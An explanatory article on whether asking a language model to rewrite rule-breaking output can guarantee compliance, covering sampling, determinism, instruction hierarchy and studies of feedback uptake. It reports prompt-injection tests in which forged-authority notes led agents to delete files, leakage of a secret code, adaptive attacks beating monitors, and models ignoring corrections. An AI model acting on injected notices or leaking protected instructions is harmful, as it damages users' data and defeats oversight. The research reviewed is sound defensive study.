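# Whether Asking a Language Model to Rewrite Its Output Can Guarantee Compliance

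## How enforcement by rewriting works and what a guarantee would mean

Enforcement by rewriting is a way to make a language model follow a rule. A program, a second model or a person checks the model's output. If the output breaks the rule, the system sends it back with a description of the fault, and the model writes again. Developers use this method to require, for example, that a reply be valid JSON (a data format that other programs can read), stay under a hundred characters, or leave out personal data. The method needs no retraining and often works. Whether it can guarantee compliance depends on how the model produces text, on the system around it, and on what "guarantee" means.

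### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and in Claude models it averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model's context is everything it reads before generating the next token: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, any documents the system has added, and the tokens generated so far.

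The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the context, computes new probabilities from the longer text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

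A setting called temperature, τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. The system divides each score $u_i$ by τ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

At a temperature of τ = 1, the toy probabilities are unchanged. The probability of "all" rises to .59 at 0.5 and to .95 at 0.1. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. A temperature of 0 means always taking the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. At any temperature above 0, softmax gives every token some probability. Even at 0.1, the word "your" has about one chance in 63,000.

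Instructions enter this process through the same context as all other text. Whether a developer writes "never give out an email address" at the start or a program sends a complaint about the last draft, the added words shift the probabilities. They do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network. A request for a rewrite can therefore make a compliant text more likely, but nothing in the mechanism forces that probability to one.

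### The loop, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses a model to draft replies to customers. Ms Keller writes that her kettle arrived broken. The model drafts: "We are sorry about the kettle. We will refund your £40 by Friday and send the confirmation to m.keller@example.com." This draft breaks both of the shop's rules. Rule A forbids including a customer's email address in any reply. Rule B forbids promising a refund that no record supports, and the shop has none for Ms Keller.

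That draft, the first output, goes to the checker, which is the program, model or person that accepts or rejects it. For rule A, a program is nearly enough. It can search for anything shaped like an email address and compare the result with the customer's file, but a simple search would miss an address the model wrote as "m dot keller at example dot com". In an example from Guardrails AI, a company that publishes a library of such checks, a checker for personal data finds "john.doe@example.com" in a sentence and the library replaces it with a placeholder.

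Rule B is harder to check because, although one database query shows whether a refund record exists, deciding whether a sentence promises a refund takes judgement. "We will refund your £40" is clearly a promise, and so is "You won't be out of pocket", even though it doesn't mention a refund. "We'll make this right" could go either way. The shop needs a person or another model to read the reply, and either can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets through a reply that breaks the rule, while a false rejection stops a reply that obeys it. A checker that never makes a false acceptance is called sound. Rule A comes close to having a sound checker, but as far as anyone knows, Rule B does not.

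When the checker rejects the draft, a program writes the correction, a message that tells the model which rule it broke and asks for a new version. The program usually does this by inserting the checker's error text into a template. In the example in Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, a model outputs "damn you!", the checker returns an error listing the forbidden words, and the library puts that error into a new prompt. For Ms Keller, the correction might read: "Your reply contains a customer's email address and promises a refund for which there is no record. Rewrite it without either."

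The model then generates the revision as a whole new text, token by token, with the old draft and the correction in its context. It does not edit the old draft in place, so the second check has to cover the entire revision and every rule, including the ones the first draft obeyed.

If the revision also fails, the cycle repeats, so somebody has to set a limit on attempts. They also have to choose a fallback for when the limit is reached, such as a fixed refusal or a referral to a member of staff.

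Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, wrote the cycle down formally for DSPy, a framework for building programs out of several model calls. The developer supplies a true-or-false test *e*, an error message *m* and a maximum number of retries *R*; the system keeps a count *r* of the retries so far. There are three cases:

1. If *e* is true, the program goes on to its next step and the count returns to zero.
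2. If *e* is false and *r* < *R*, the model runs again with its failed output and the message *m* in the prompt, and *r* goes up by one.
3. If *e* is false and *r* ≥ *R*, the retries are over.

With *R* = 2, the model gets three tries. If all three fail, the outcome depends on which of two commands the developer chose. "Assert" halts the program with an error, which engineers would call failing closed. "Suggest" logs a warning and passes the faulty output to the next step, which they would call failing open.

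The Assert and Suggest commands can use the same model, corrections and number of tries. They differ in a few lines of ordinary code that run after the model has finished. Under Assert, this code blocks all text that failed the test, while Suggest may let some of it through.

The correction template, the counter, the comparison of *r* with *R* and the fallback are ordinary code, so a person can read them and know what they will do. The model writes the first output and the revisions. The checker can be code or a model, depending on the rule. If it is a model, ordinary code handles only the steps around generating and checking the text.

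### Two promises

Someone who tells the shop's owner that the assistant is "guaranteed" to keep rule B could mean either of two things.

The release guarantee is that the system never releases an output that breaks the rule. Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The completion guarantee is that the system eventually produces a useful output that obeys the rule. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens.

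It is easy to have a release guarantee without a completion guarantee. Suppose the shop switched the model off and answered every message with "Thank you for writing. A colleague will reply within two working days." This reply contains no email address and promises no refund, so it would never break rule A or rule B, whatever customers wrote, but it would also never help anyone with a kettle. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which is harmless but completely useless.

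Nobody would build a shop assistant that way, but Amazon's cloud service offers a milder version as a standard feature. Customers can choose to have a model's output blocked and replaced with a preset message, an option listed in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Like the shop's stock reply, the preset message is safe because somebody wrote it beforehand and had time to check it.

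A rewrite loop with a sound checker and no limit on attempts also has the release guarantee, however bad the model is, because it releases a text only when the checker accepts it. It has no completion guarantee, because the model might fail every time and the loop would never end. If the loop has a limit and sends a stock reply when it reaches that limit, the customer is certain to receive something, but whether it is useful still depends on the model.

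So how reliably the model follows corrections affects completion but has almost no effect on release, which depends on the checker and the fallback. A shop that improves its corrections will send fewer stock replies, which is useful, but it will be no better protected against sending a promise that the checker for rule B misses.

### Deterministic and compliant

A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, but that output is compliant only if it obeys the rule. People confuse determinism with compliance, perhaps because when a model draws its words at random, removing the randomness seems likely to make it reliable.

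Greedy decoding does not always remove the randomness in practice. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as deterministic, meaning that the same context and model yield the same string, but Anthropic warns its customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so Ms Keller's reply could vary with the number of other people using it.

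Engineers can fix this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that can repeat its outputs exactly, even at temperatures above 0, if the user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. The average slowdown in the group's tests was about 34 per cent.

Determinism does not make a model compliant. A deterministic model that puts Ms Keller's address in its reply will do so every time it gets the same input. A program that picks at random among three approved stock replies never breaks a rule. Determinism does make results repeatable, so the shop can replay a bad reply to find out what went wrong, and a test that passed yesterday on a given input will pass today. But passing that test doesn't show that the model will handle the next customer's message correctly, because that message is a different input.

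### From a training method to one tool among several

The loop's best-known predecessor was used to produce training data, not to police live output. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without people labelling harmful answers by hand. They gave a model prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. After the model answered, they asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer and then to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the wifi case, the model first recommended an app, and its revision advised against the break-in and mentioned the legal trouble. Each round used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. Four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts produced over 700,000 revised answers, on which the researchers trained a new model.

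Bai and colleagues reported that the first revision "almost always removed most aspects of harmfulness", which means that some revisions failed to do so and that even successful ones could leave some harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions still tended to be less harmful than the originals. Sometimes the model wrote a critique where it should have written a revision. This is good enough for training data, since a few bad examples among hundreds of thousands barely change the result. But a shop sends each reply to a customer, who would see whatever harm the revision left in.

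Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, moved the cycle to the moment of use. One model writes a draft, writes feedback on the draft, and rewrites it in light of the feedback, for at most four rounds. On most of their seven tasks this helped a good deal. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score went from 15 to 45 per cent. That task is close to rule-following, and the result is a fair picture of the method: a threefold improvement that still ends far short of full marks. (The models are those of 2023, and current ones do much better at the underlying tasks.)

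*Self-Refine* relies on the model to check its own output, which worked poorly in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of instances, and its solve rate rose only from 74.8 to 75.0 per cent. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues also return the last draft when the rounds run out, even if it still has faults. That is sensible for improving prose, but when the aim is enforcement, it can let non-compliant output through.

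By 2025 engineers were treating the request to the model as one option on a menu. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, defined a small language for rules on agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or moving money. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. Their opening example fires before a bank transfer, tests whether the recipient is a family member, and if not asks the user to confirm. AgentSpec offers four enforcement functions:

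- "stop" ends the task.
- "user_inspection" pauses until a person allows the action or halts it.
- "invoke_action" carries out an action that the developer chose in advance.
- "llm_self_examine" tells the model that it has violated a rule and lets it plan a corrective action.

In Wang and colleagues' formal definition of self-examination, the function that planned the offending action also plans its replacement, with the notice of violation as new input. In their definitions of the other three options, a program or a person determines the next step, without the model. If the shop wrote rule A in this language, "stop" would keep Ms Keller's address out of the outgoing mail whenever the condition detected it. Self-examination would have the model write another draft, which might still contain the address.

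Guardrails AI's library has similar options. "Reask" sends the output back to the model, "fix" edits the text with code, "refrain" returns nothing, and "noop" records the failure but still releases the text. A combined option edits the text with code first and asks the model only if the edited text still fails. For complicated applications, Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends raising an error and letting the developer's code decide what to do, rather than relying on reasks and fixes.

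*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple a language model with a system of executable rules, gives the fullest account of the loop as an engineering component. In its "Critique and Repair" pattern, the rule system classifies the failure, describes it, and prompts the model again with the faulty reply included. The loop stops after a set number of attempts, or sooner if the same error message appears twice, since a repeated message suggests that the model is stuck. In one recorded run, the model left the final full stop off a rule. The correction included the message "expected '.'", and the second draft passed. Corrections that named the fix succeeded on the first request in 10 of 10 cases, compared with 5 of 10 for corrections that did not. The sample is tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction.

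The catalogue distinguishes six kinds of failure, and asking again is the main answer to only one of them.

| Failure | Response in the catalogue | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | Ask again with the problem stated, up to a limit | The reply lacks the order number field |
| Not grounded | Reject the statement and give the reason | A refund promise with no record behind it |
| Not allowed | Refuse, and give the model the reason on its next turn | The customer's email address |
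| Incomplete | Work out what is missing and treat the answer as unknown | Ms Keller asked two questions and got one answer |
| Failed call | Stop and report the reason | The model did not respond |
| Plausible but wrong | Nothing in the reply reveals it; bring in evidence, a second reader or a person | A refund promise worded so that the checker misses it |

Handschuh and colleagues include the last row so that nobody takes a passed check as protection against errors of that kind. Violations of Rule B can count as "not grounded" or "plausible but wrong", depending on the checker. If the checker recognises "you won't be out of pocket" as a promise, a program can look for the refund record, find none and reject the reply. If it doesn't, the model receives no correction, the loop ends at its first pass, and Ms Keller receives the reply with the promise still in it.

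## Why a correction changes the odds but does not bind the model

Suppose the checker catches both faults in the draft to Ms Keller, and the shop's program sends the correction telling the model to leave out the email address and the refund. The correction only adds a few dozen tokens to the model's context, even though it is worded like an order.

### The probability of a revision

Write *x* for the task (the shop's standing instructions and Ms Keller's message), *d* for the rejected draft and *c* for the correction. The revision *y* is a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the last of which marks the end. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that comes before it:

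$$P(y \mid x, d, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, d, c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The correction *c* appears in every factor, so it can change all of them. After "send the confirmation to", a good correction lowers the probability of "m.keller" and raises that of "you", perhaps by a factor of thousands. But it does this by changing the scores that go into softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero because the exponential of any finite number is positive. The product of these factors, which is the probability of the whole output, is therefore also above zero.

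This holds for every finite text that the vocabulary can spell, including all the texts that break rule A or rule B. Their probabilities add up to the chance that the revision breaks a rule. A correction can shrink that sum but can't make it zero. (Computers do round extremely small probabilities down to zero, but a fault that the model has just produced is unlikely to be that improbable.)

The argument covers plain sampling, in which the system can draw any token in the vocabulary. Many systems first narrow the choice. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the earlier four-word example, top-k with *k* = 2 leaves "all" and "the", while top-p with *p* = 0.9 drops only "that". Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token. The system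 cannot draw a dropped token at that step, so these methods make some texts impossible.

Truncation drops tokens for being improbable, whether or not they break a rule. If the first token of Ms Keller's address is the most probable one, greedy decoding picks it every time. A program can instead mask tokens because they break a rule, which does guarantee compliance with some rules. To guarantee compliance through truncation, someone would have to know which texts remain possible for every input the shop might receive. Nobody has checked this, and nobody could try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of a hundred tokens.

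The shop may not be able to choose the truncation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, and some values for these settings return an error.

### Small chances over many replies

A chance above zero could still be too small to care about. Whether it is depends on how much text the system produces. Suppose that at each token the chance of a violation is 1 in 100,000, and that a reply has 400 tokens. The chance of at least one violation in a reply is

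$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{400} \approx 0.004$$

or about 0.4 per cent. Over a million replies, that makes about 4,000 that break a rule. A correction that cuts the chance per token tenfold still leaves about 400. To expect fewer than one bad reply in a million, the shop would need a chance per token below 1 in 400 million.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every token has the same chance of being a violation, independently of the others. Neither is true of real text. An email address takes several tokens, and once the model has written "m.keller@", the rest is almost certain to follow. If violating tokens came in runs of eight, the same rate per token would spoil about 500 replies instead of 4,000. The risk also varies between customers. Someone with a broken kettle is much more likely to get an unsupported promise of a refund than someone asking about opening hours.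 At that average rate, 4,000 is therefore closer to a ceiling, because a million replies would contain about 4,000 violating tokens, which can spoil at most that many replies.

### Why temperature zero does not help

Even if random draws cause 4,000 bad replies, setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee compliance, because the model can then repeat its violations. If the loop sends the same correction with the same draft, it should get the same failed revision back.

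Even at temperature 0, a model might not give the same answer every time, because the batching and rounding effects described earlier can change which token ranks highest. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model (an open-weight model from Alibaba) to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab used software that kept the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

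Later work showed that such switches happen where the model's top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent), always where the top two scores lay within 0.05 of each other. Only 4.3 per cent of steps were that close. Rerunning the texts one at a time changed nothing. Small chances add up here too, and in their tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

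It doesn't matter whether the model gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens or New York City, but the near-tie could just as well be between "We will refund" and "We will look into". The shop could then replay Ms Keller's message with the same correction and get a compliant revision, even though it had sent her a noncompliant one on a busy afternoon.

The shop's standing instructions are the same for every customer, so a server may store its calculations for that part and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that this reuse can also make answers differ, even when the server handles each request alone instead of in a batch, because it changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass.

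All the known remedies have drawbacks. Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no switches in 32-bit arithmetic, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation. They also trained models to separate their top two scores more clearly, which reduced the share of differing answers to 38.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The deterministic mode of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, is still a beta feature that operators have to switch on, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that people use deterministic generation mostly for debugging and verification because it is slow.

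### What competes with the correction

The correction strongly influences the next tokens because it comes last in the context and states what was wrong. The other terms in the formula and the model's weights also influence them.

A correction competes with other instructions, including the developer's standing instructions. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of precedence for instructions that conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) ranks the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, then earlier conversation, then text returned by tools. A rewrite loop often sends its correction as a user's message, which ranks below the standing instructions. If the shop's standing instructions include "always tell the customer where the confirmation will go", a correction telling the model to remove the address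 conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, and a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly might leave the address in.

Models don't follow it perfectly. Kariyappa and Suh, who work at Nvidia, read the written reasoning of three models to find where they went wrong. They separated three kinds of failure:

- The model misses or misstates a relevant instruction.
- It finds the instructions but gives the wrong one precedence.
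- It reasons correctly and then writes a reply that breaks the rule anyway.

Missed instructions became more common as conversations grew longer. In one test, the standing instructions told Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time with one unrelated exchange in the conversation, and never with eight. Yet when the researchers asked the same model whether the messages conflicted, or whether the reply broke the rule, it almost always answered correctly. This is encouraging for rewrite loops, because a correction repeats the rule at the end of the context, where the model is most likely to use it.

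The third kind of failure is more awkward because the model isn't missing anything that a correction could supply. In one example, the standing instructions contained a secret code and a rule never to reveal it. A user asked for the instructions as pseudocode (a program written in ordinary words). The model's reasoning included a reminder that the code must not appear in the reply, but the reply contained it anyway. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on the safety tasks were of this type, though it had few failures overall.

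The rejected draft can also weaken the effect of the correction. The loop includes the draft so that the model can see what to fix, but this also puts m.keller@example.com and a fluent paragraph built around a refund in the context, where the model can copy them.

Models also have habits from training, which no message in the context removes. Anthropic's migration guide gives a recent example. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stops Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning at length before it answers, but in Anthropic's tests, the same kind of line did not stop the newer Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. The company advises developers to delete the line and lower the effort level, a request setting. This habit concerns reasoning and not the content of replies, but it fits a familiar pattern in which an instruction that worked on one version of a model can stop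 working on the next.

The model cannot be sure who wrote a correction. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that standing instructions, stored notes and tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate the parts, and an attacker may be unable to forge them, but a claim of authority inside a message is only text. A customer could type something that looks like a correction from the shop. The model may obey a forged correction if it trusts all such messages, or ignore a real one if it doubts them.

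The program around the model can keep its own record of where each message came from, so it doesn't have this problem. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes programs that mark which messages a person typed and treat whatever the model returns as "a request, not a decision".

### When someone chooses the input to break the rule

Ms Keller only wants a working kettle, so anything in her message that works against the correction is there by accident. Other users may look for text that outweighs the correction. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery et al., 2023) proves that such text always exists under certain assumptions.

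They give each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as honesty about refunds. They then write the model's probability distribution over text, *P*, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. α is greater than zero, however small.
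2. The bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
3. The two parts stay distinguishable. However much text from the bad part has gone before, its next sentence is on average more probable under the bad part than under the good part, by more than β on a logarithmic scale.

Then for any margin ε above zero there is a prompt after which the expected score of the model's next sentence falls below γ + ε. The number of sentences the prompt needs is at most

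$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof relies on how a prompt reweights the mixture. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in its favour by about $e^{\beta}$. If α is one in 66 million and β is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The bad part has about 5 per cent of the weight after three sentences, 88 per cent after four and 99.9 per cent after five. Making a behaviour very rare therefore protects little, because the length of the prompt needed to elicit it grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

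Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that a fixed prompt encouraging good behaviour makes the attacker write more, with the extra text proportional to the prompt's length. In their experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, such a prompt delayed the change to bad behaviour by about one sentence. Generating *n* replies and keeping the best adds (log *n*)/β sentences to the attack, so with β = 5, even choosing the best of 1,000 replies adds fewer than two. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling are also vulnerable, because the whole distribution moves towards the bad part.

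Like the encouraging prompt, a correction moves weight towards the good part. By the same arithmetic, a rejected draft that breaks the rule moves some weight back.

How much this proves depends on the assumptions. The mixture is a weak assumption because any distribution can be written as one, but the second and third assumptions are much stronger. A model might have a tiny chance of producing every bad sentence and still contain no part that behaves badly *whatever the prompt*, so the softmax argument doesn't establish that such a part exists. Nobody can extract the real parts from a model, and Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins. The result covers only the next sentence and assumes each sentence is scored correctly, which is optimistic for sentences like "We'll make this right". It also doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely (α = 0),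 if training can do that. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on text to defend against other text, but it doesn't prove that every rule on every model will break.

Leong tested something close to whether recognising a hostile message stops a model from acting on it, using ten models that could delete files. Their stored notes included a notice with forged authority that told them to delete everything, and their standing instructions did not forbid deletion. Leong also told the models to analyse the notice before acting, and logged 3,000 responses in full.

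The models called the deletion tool in 509 of them. In 25 of the 509, two other models acting as judges agreed that the response had itself described the notice as forged or untrustworthy. Many of the 25 were repeats, leaving 12 distinct texts. Eighteen came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven from GPT-4.1-nano, and a third judge read the seven as stating only that the notice couldn't be verified. So recognising a forgery and acting on it anyway does happen, but it was rare. (An earlier version of the study made it look common, because it relied on a keyword search that also counted phrases like "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". Leong has since withdrawn that reading.)

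Seven of the ten models never deleted anything when told to analyse first, including GPT-5.4, which had deleted in all 150 trials without that instruction. But GPT-4.1-mini deleted in 6 of 150 trials with one version of the instruction and in all 150 with a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request. Without any instruction to analyse, each of the ten models carried out a note's casual request in at least 71 of 150 trials when the note gave a plausible reason and claimed no authority. Nothing forbade deletion, so this wasn't disobedience, but spotting false claims of authority would not have been enough to prevent it.

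### Average and worst case

Results like these make a single compliance rate hard to interpret. Average compliance depends on a collection of inputs *D*, such as last month's customer messages. Worst-case compliance is the lowest rate for any input at all:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[P(\text{obeys} \mid x)\right] \qquad \text{worst case} = \inf_x P(\text{obeys} \mid x)$$

The model alone can guarantee that released output complies only if its probability of complying is 1 even in the worst case. That probability can average 99.9 per cent and still be zero in the worst case.

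In Leong's tests, a fixed attack caused deletions far more often than varied prompts did on average. The attack, which named a protected folder, got the vulnerable models to delete it in 40 to 100 per cent of trials. Across 50 varied prompts that didn't name the folder, the average deletion rate over 29 models was 1.21 per cent under the rule Leong had fixed in advance, or 12.9 per cent if deleting a folder that contained the protected one also counted. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ, but an attacker would prefer the first prompt to a random one from the second set.

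Kariyappa and Suh found a similar gap when they tried to repair the failures. They built one monitor that checks the input for conflicting instructions while the model is writing, and another that uses a rewrite loop in which the model checks its own draft against the higher-ranking instructions. On OpenAI's GPT-5.3, the stronger monitor cut violations by 86 per cent when the attacks were fixed in advance, but by only 45 per cent when the attacks adapted to the defence.

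The shop can use its logs to estimate its average but not to find its worst case, because the logs contain only messages that customers have already sent.

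## How often models do what a correction asks

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often models do what a correction asks. The averages range from under half of the time to nearly all of it, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers asked the models to do.

A model can fail to satisfy a correction because it is unable to, or because it doesn't act on the correction even though it could. Any current model can write Ms Keller a reply with no email address in it, so if the address appears again in the revision, the model failed to act. A model told that it added up her refund wrongly, however, might try again and get another wrong total. The shop could fix that with a stronger model or a more helpful correction. More information may not help if the model already had everything it needed and didn't use it.

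### Corrections that withhold the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to give models nearly ideal feedback. A "solver" model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained which step had failed and how to reach the right answer. The second model could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds.

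The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Jiang and colleagues compared each one with a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal model that made full use of the feedback. All of them levelled off below the ceiling, and even the best stayed 15 to 25 per cent below it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

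These models are now old, so the results provide little evidence about current ones. The experiment also doesn't separate models that couldn't make a correction from models that could but didn't. The feedback model had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter replaced any final answer it did reveal with "[masked]", so the solver still had to do the mathematics. In one task the models had to multiply decimal numbers by the rules of base 16. None got above 20 per cent after ten rounds, most likely because they couldn't do it. A correction that enforces a rule seldom hides the answer like this.

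On multiple-choice questions, the models often stuck to one or two options for several rounds, even after the feedback had shown that those options were wrong. This is harder to attribute to inability than the other observations, because a model that never repeated a rejected answer would get any four-option question right by its fourth attempt, even if it knew nothing about the subject.

### Corrections that state the fix

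Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested something closer to a rewrite loop. They took 500 hard questions from real users, with answers by OpenAI's o3, and had a model damage each answer in four ways. It might swap cause and effect, reverse a condition, name the wrong thing or drop a crucial detail. In one example, a database command that deleted inactive accounts became one that deleted every account.

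Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then had to improve the damaged answers. Sometimes they received a simulated user's complaint, which varied in specificity, and sometimes they received no complaint. A third model judged whether the revision had repaired the damage.

| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash: repaired | Qwen3-8B: repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
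| A complaint that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A complaint about what was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. For Qwen3-8B, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also give a second pair of figures, 42.7 per cent without a complaint and 77.9 per cent with the explanation.)

Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate of 95.6 per cent is high. The fix was spelled out, so inability can't explain much of the remaining 4.4 per cent. Some of it may be the judge's mistakes, since its verdicts matched people's well but not perfectly.

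In the first row, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3 per cent of the answers when nobody told it what was wrong, so the explanation added only about nine points. Anyone who counted successful revisions would credit the corrections with many repairs that a plain "please improve this" would also have produced. For the smaller model, the explanation added more than 30 points.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89 per cent of them when given the complaint and 70 per cent without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53 per cent with the complaint and 26 per cent without it. These results are less certain because the judge's verdicts often differed from the human annotator's. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 on the damaged answers.

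In 205 cases from the same experiments, Gemini 3 Flash repaired the damage only when it had the explanation. A judge asked to choose the better of the two versions picked the repaired answer just 54.6 per cent of the time, and otherwise picked the answer that was still wrong or called a tie. The shop should therefore ask its checker whether a reply promises a refund, rather than whether the new draft is better than the old one.

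### What models change in their revisions

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, examined the revisions themselves, using recorded runs in which a model received feedback after each failed attempt and tried again. In most runs, the model had up to five attempts. Some tasks were coding problems. Others, from the AdvancedIF benchmark, required the model to follow several instructions at once. The rest, from CLBench DKR, required it to play a specialist assistant with a long list of requirements.

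Claude Opus 5.5 read 842 revisions, listed what the feedback had asked for each time, and marked whether the revision provided it:

- 367 revisions (44 per cent) did everything the feedback asked.
- 289 (34 per cent) did some of it, at least in part.
- 186 (22 per cent) did none of it.

This figure and the 95.6 per cent for the damaged answers count different things. Feedback in Yen and colleagues' runs often contained several requests, and in the specialist tasks it was phrased as questions, not instructions. The count also gives extra weight to tasks that the model repeatedly fails to fix. A run stops when an attempt passes, so a task that the model fixes straight away contributes one revision, while a task it never fixes can contribute four. The share of tasks on which a model ignored its feedback throughout would be smaller than the 22 per cent, which is a share of revisions.

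A model assigned these labels, and no person checked the full set. A second model relabelled 165 of the revisions and agreed with the first on 80 per cent of them. Some revisions made every requested change but still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous draft had met.

The results can be very good when counted by task. Seven models passed between 40 and 67 per cent of 30 AdvancedIF tasks at the first attempt. When they were told after each failure which requirements they had met and missed, they passed between 93 and 100 per cent within five attempts, and four of the seven passed all 30. Yen and colleagues cite a similar result from RefineBench, a 2025 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, in which leading models scored close to full marks with targeted feedback but improved little through self-refinement.

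Some failures can persist even after feedback identifies them. In one AdvancedIF task, the assistant gives advice on earning extra money and must decline all other questions. A user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered, then received feedback that it should have declined. In its revisions, it kept arguing that painting still matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to painting commissions. It failed the same requirement on all five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

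GPT-5.2 can decline a question, so this is a failure to act. The feedback identified the fault, but as a verdict on a list of requirements. An instruction such as "decline this question and say nothing about painting" might have worked better, but nobody tried that in this run.

### Sending the same answer again

A model most clearly ignores a correction when it returns its old output unchanged, which a program can detect without any judgement. On the coding tasks, Yen and colleagues found that 48 per cent of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

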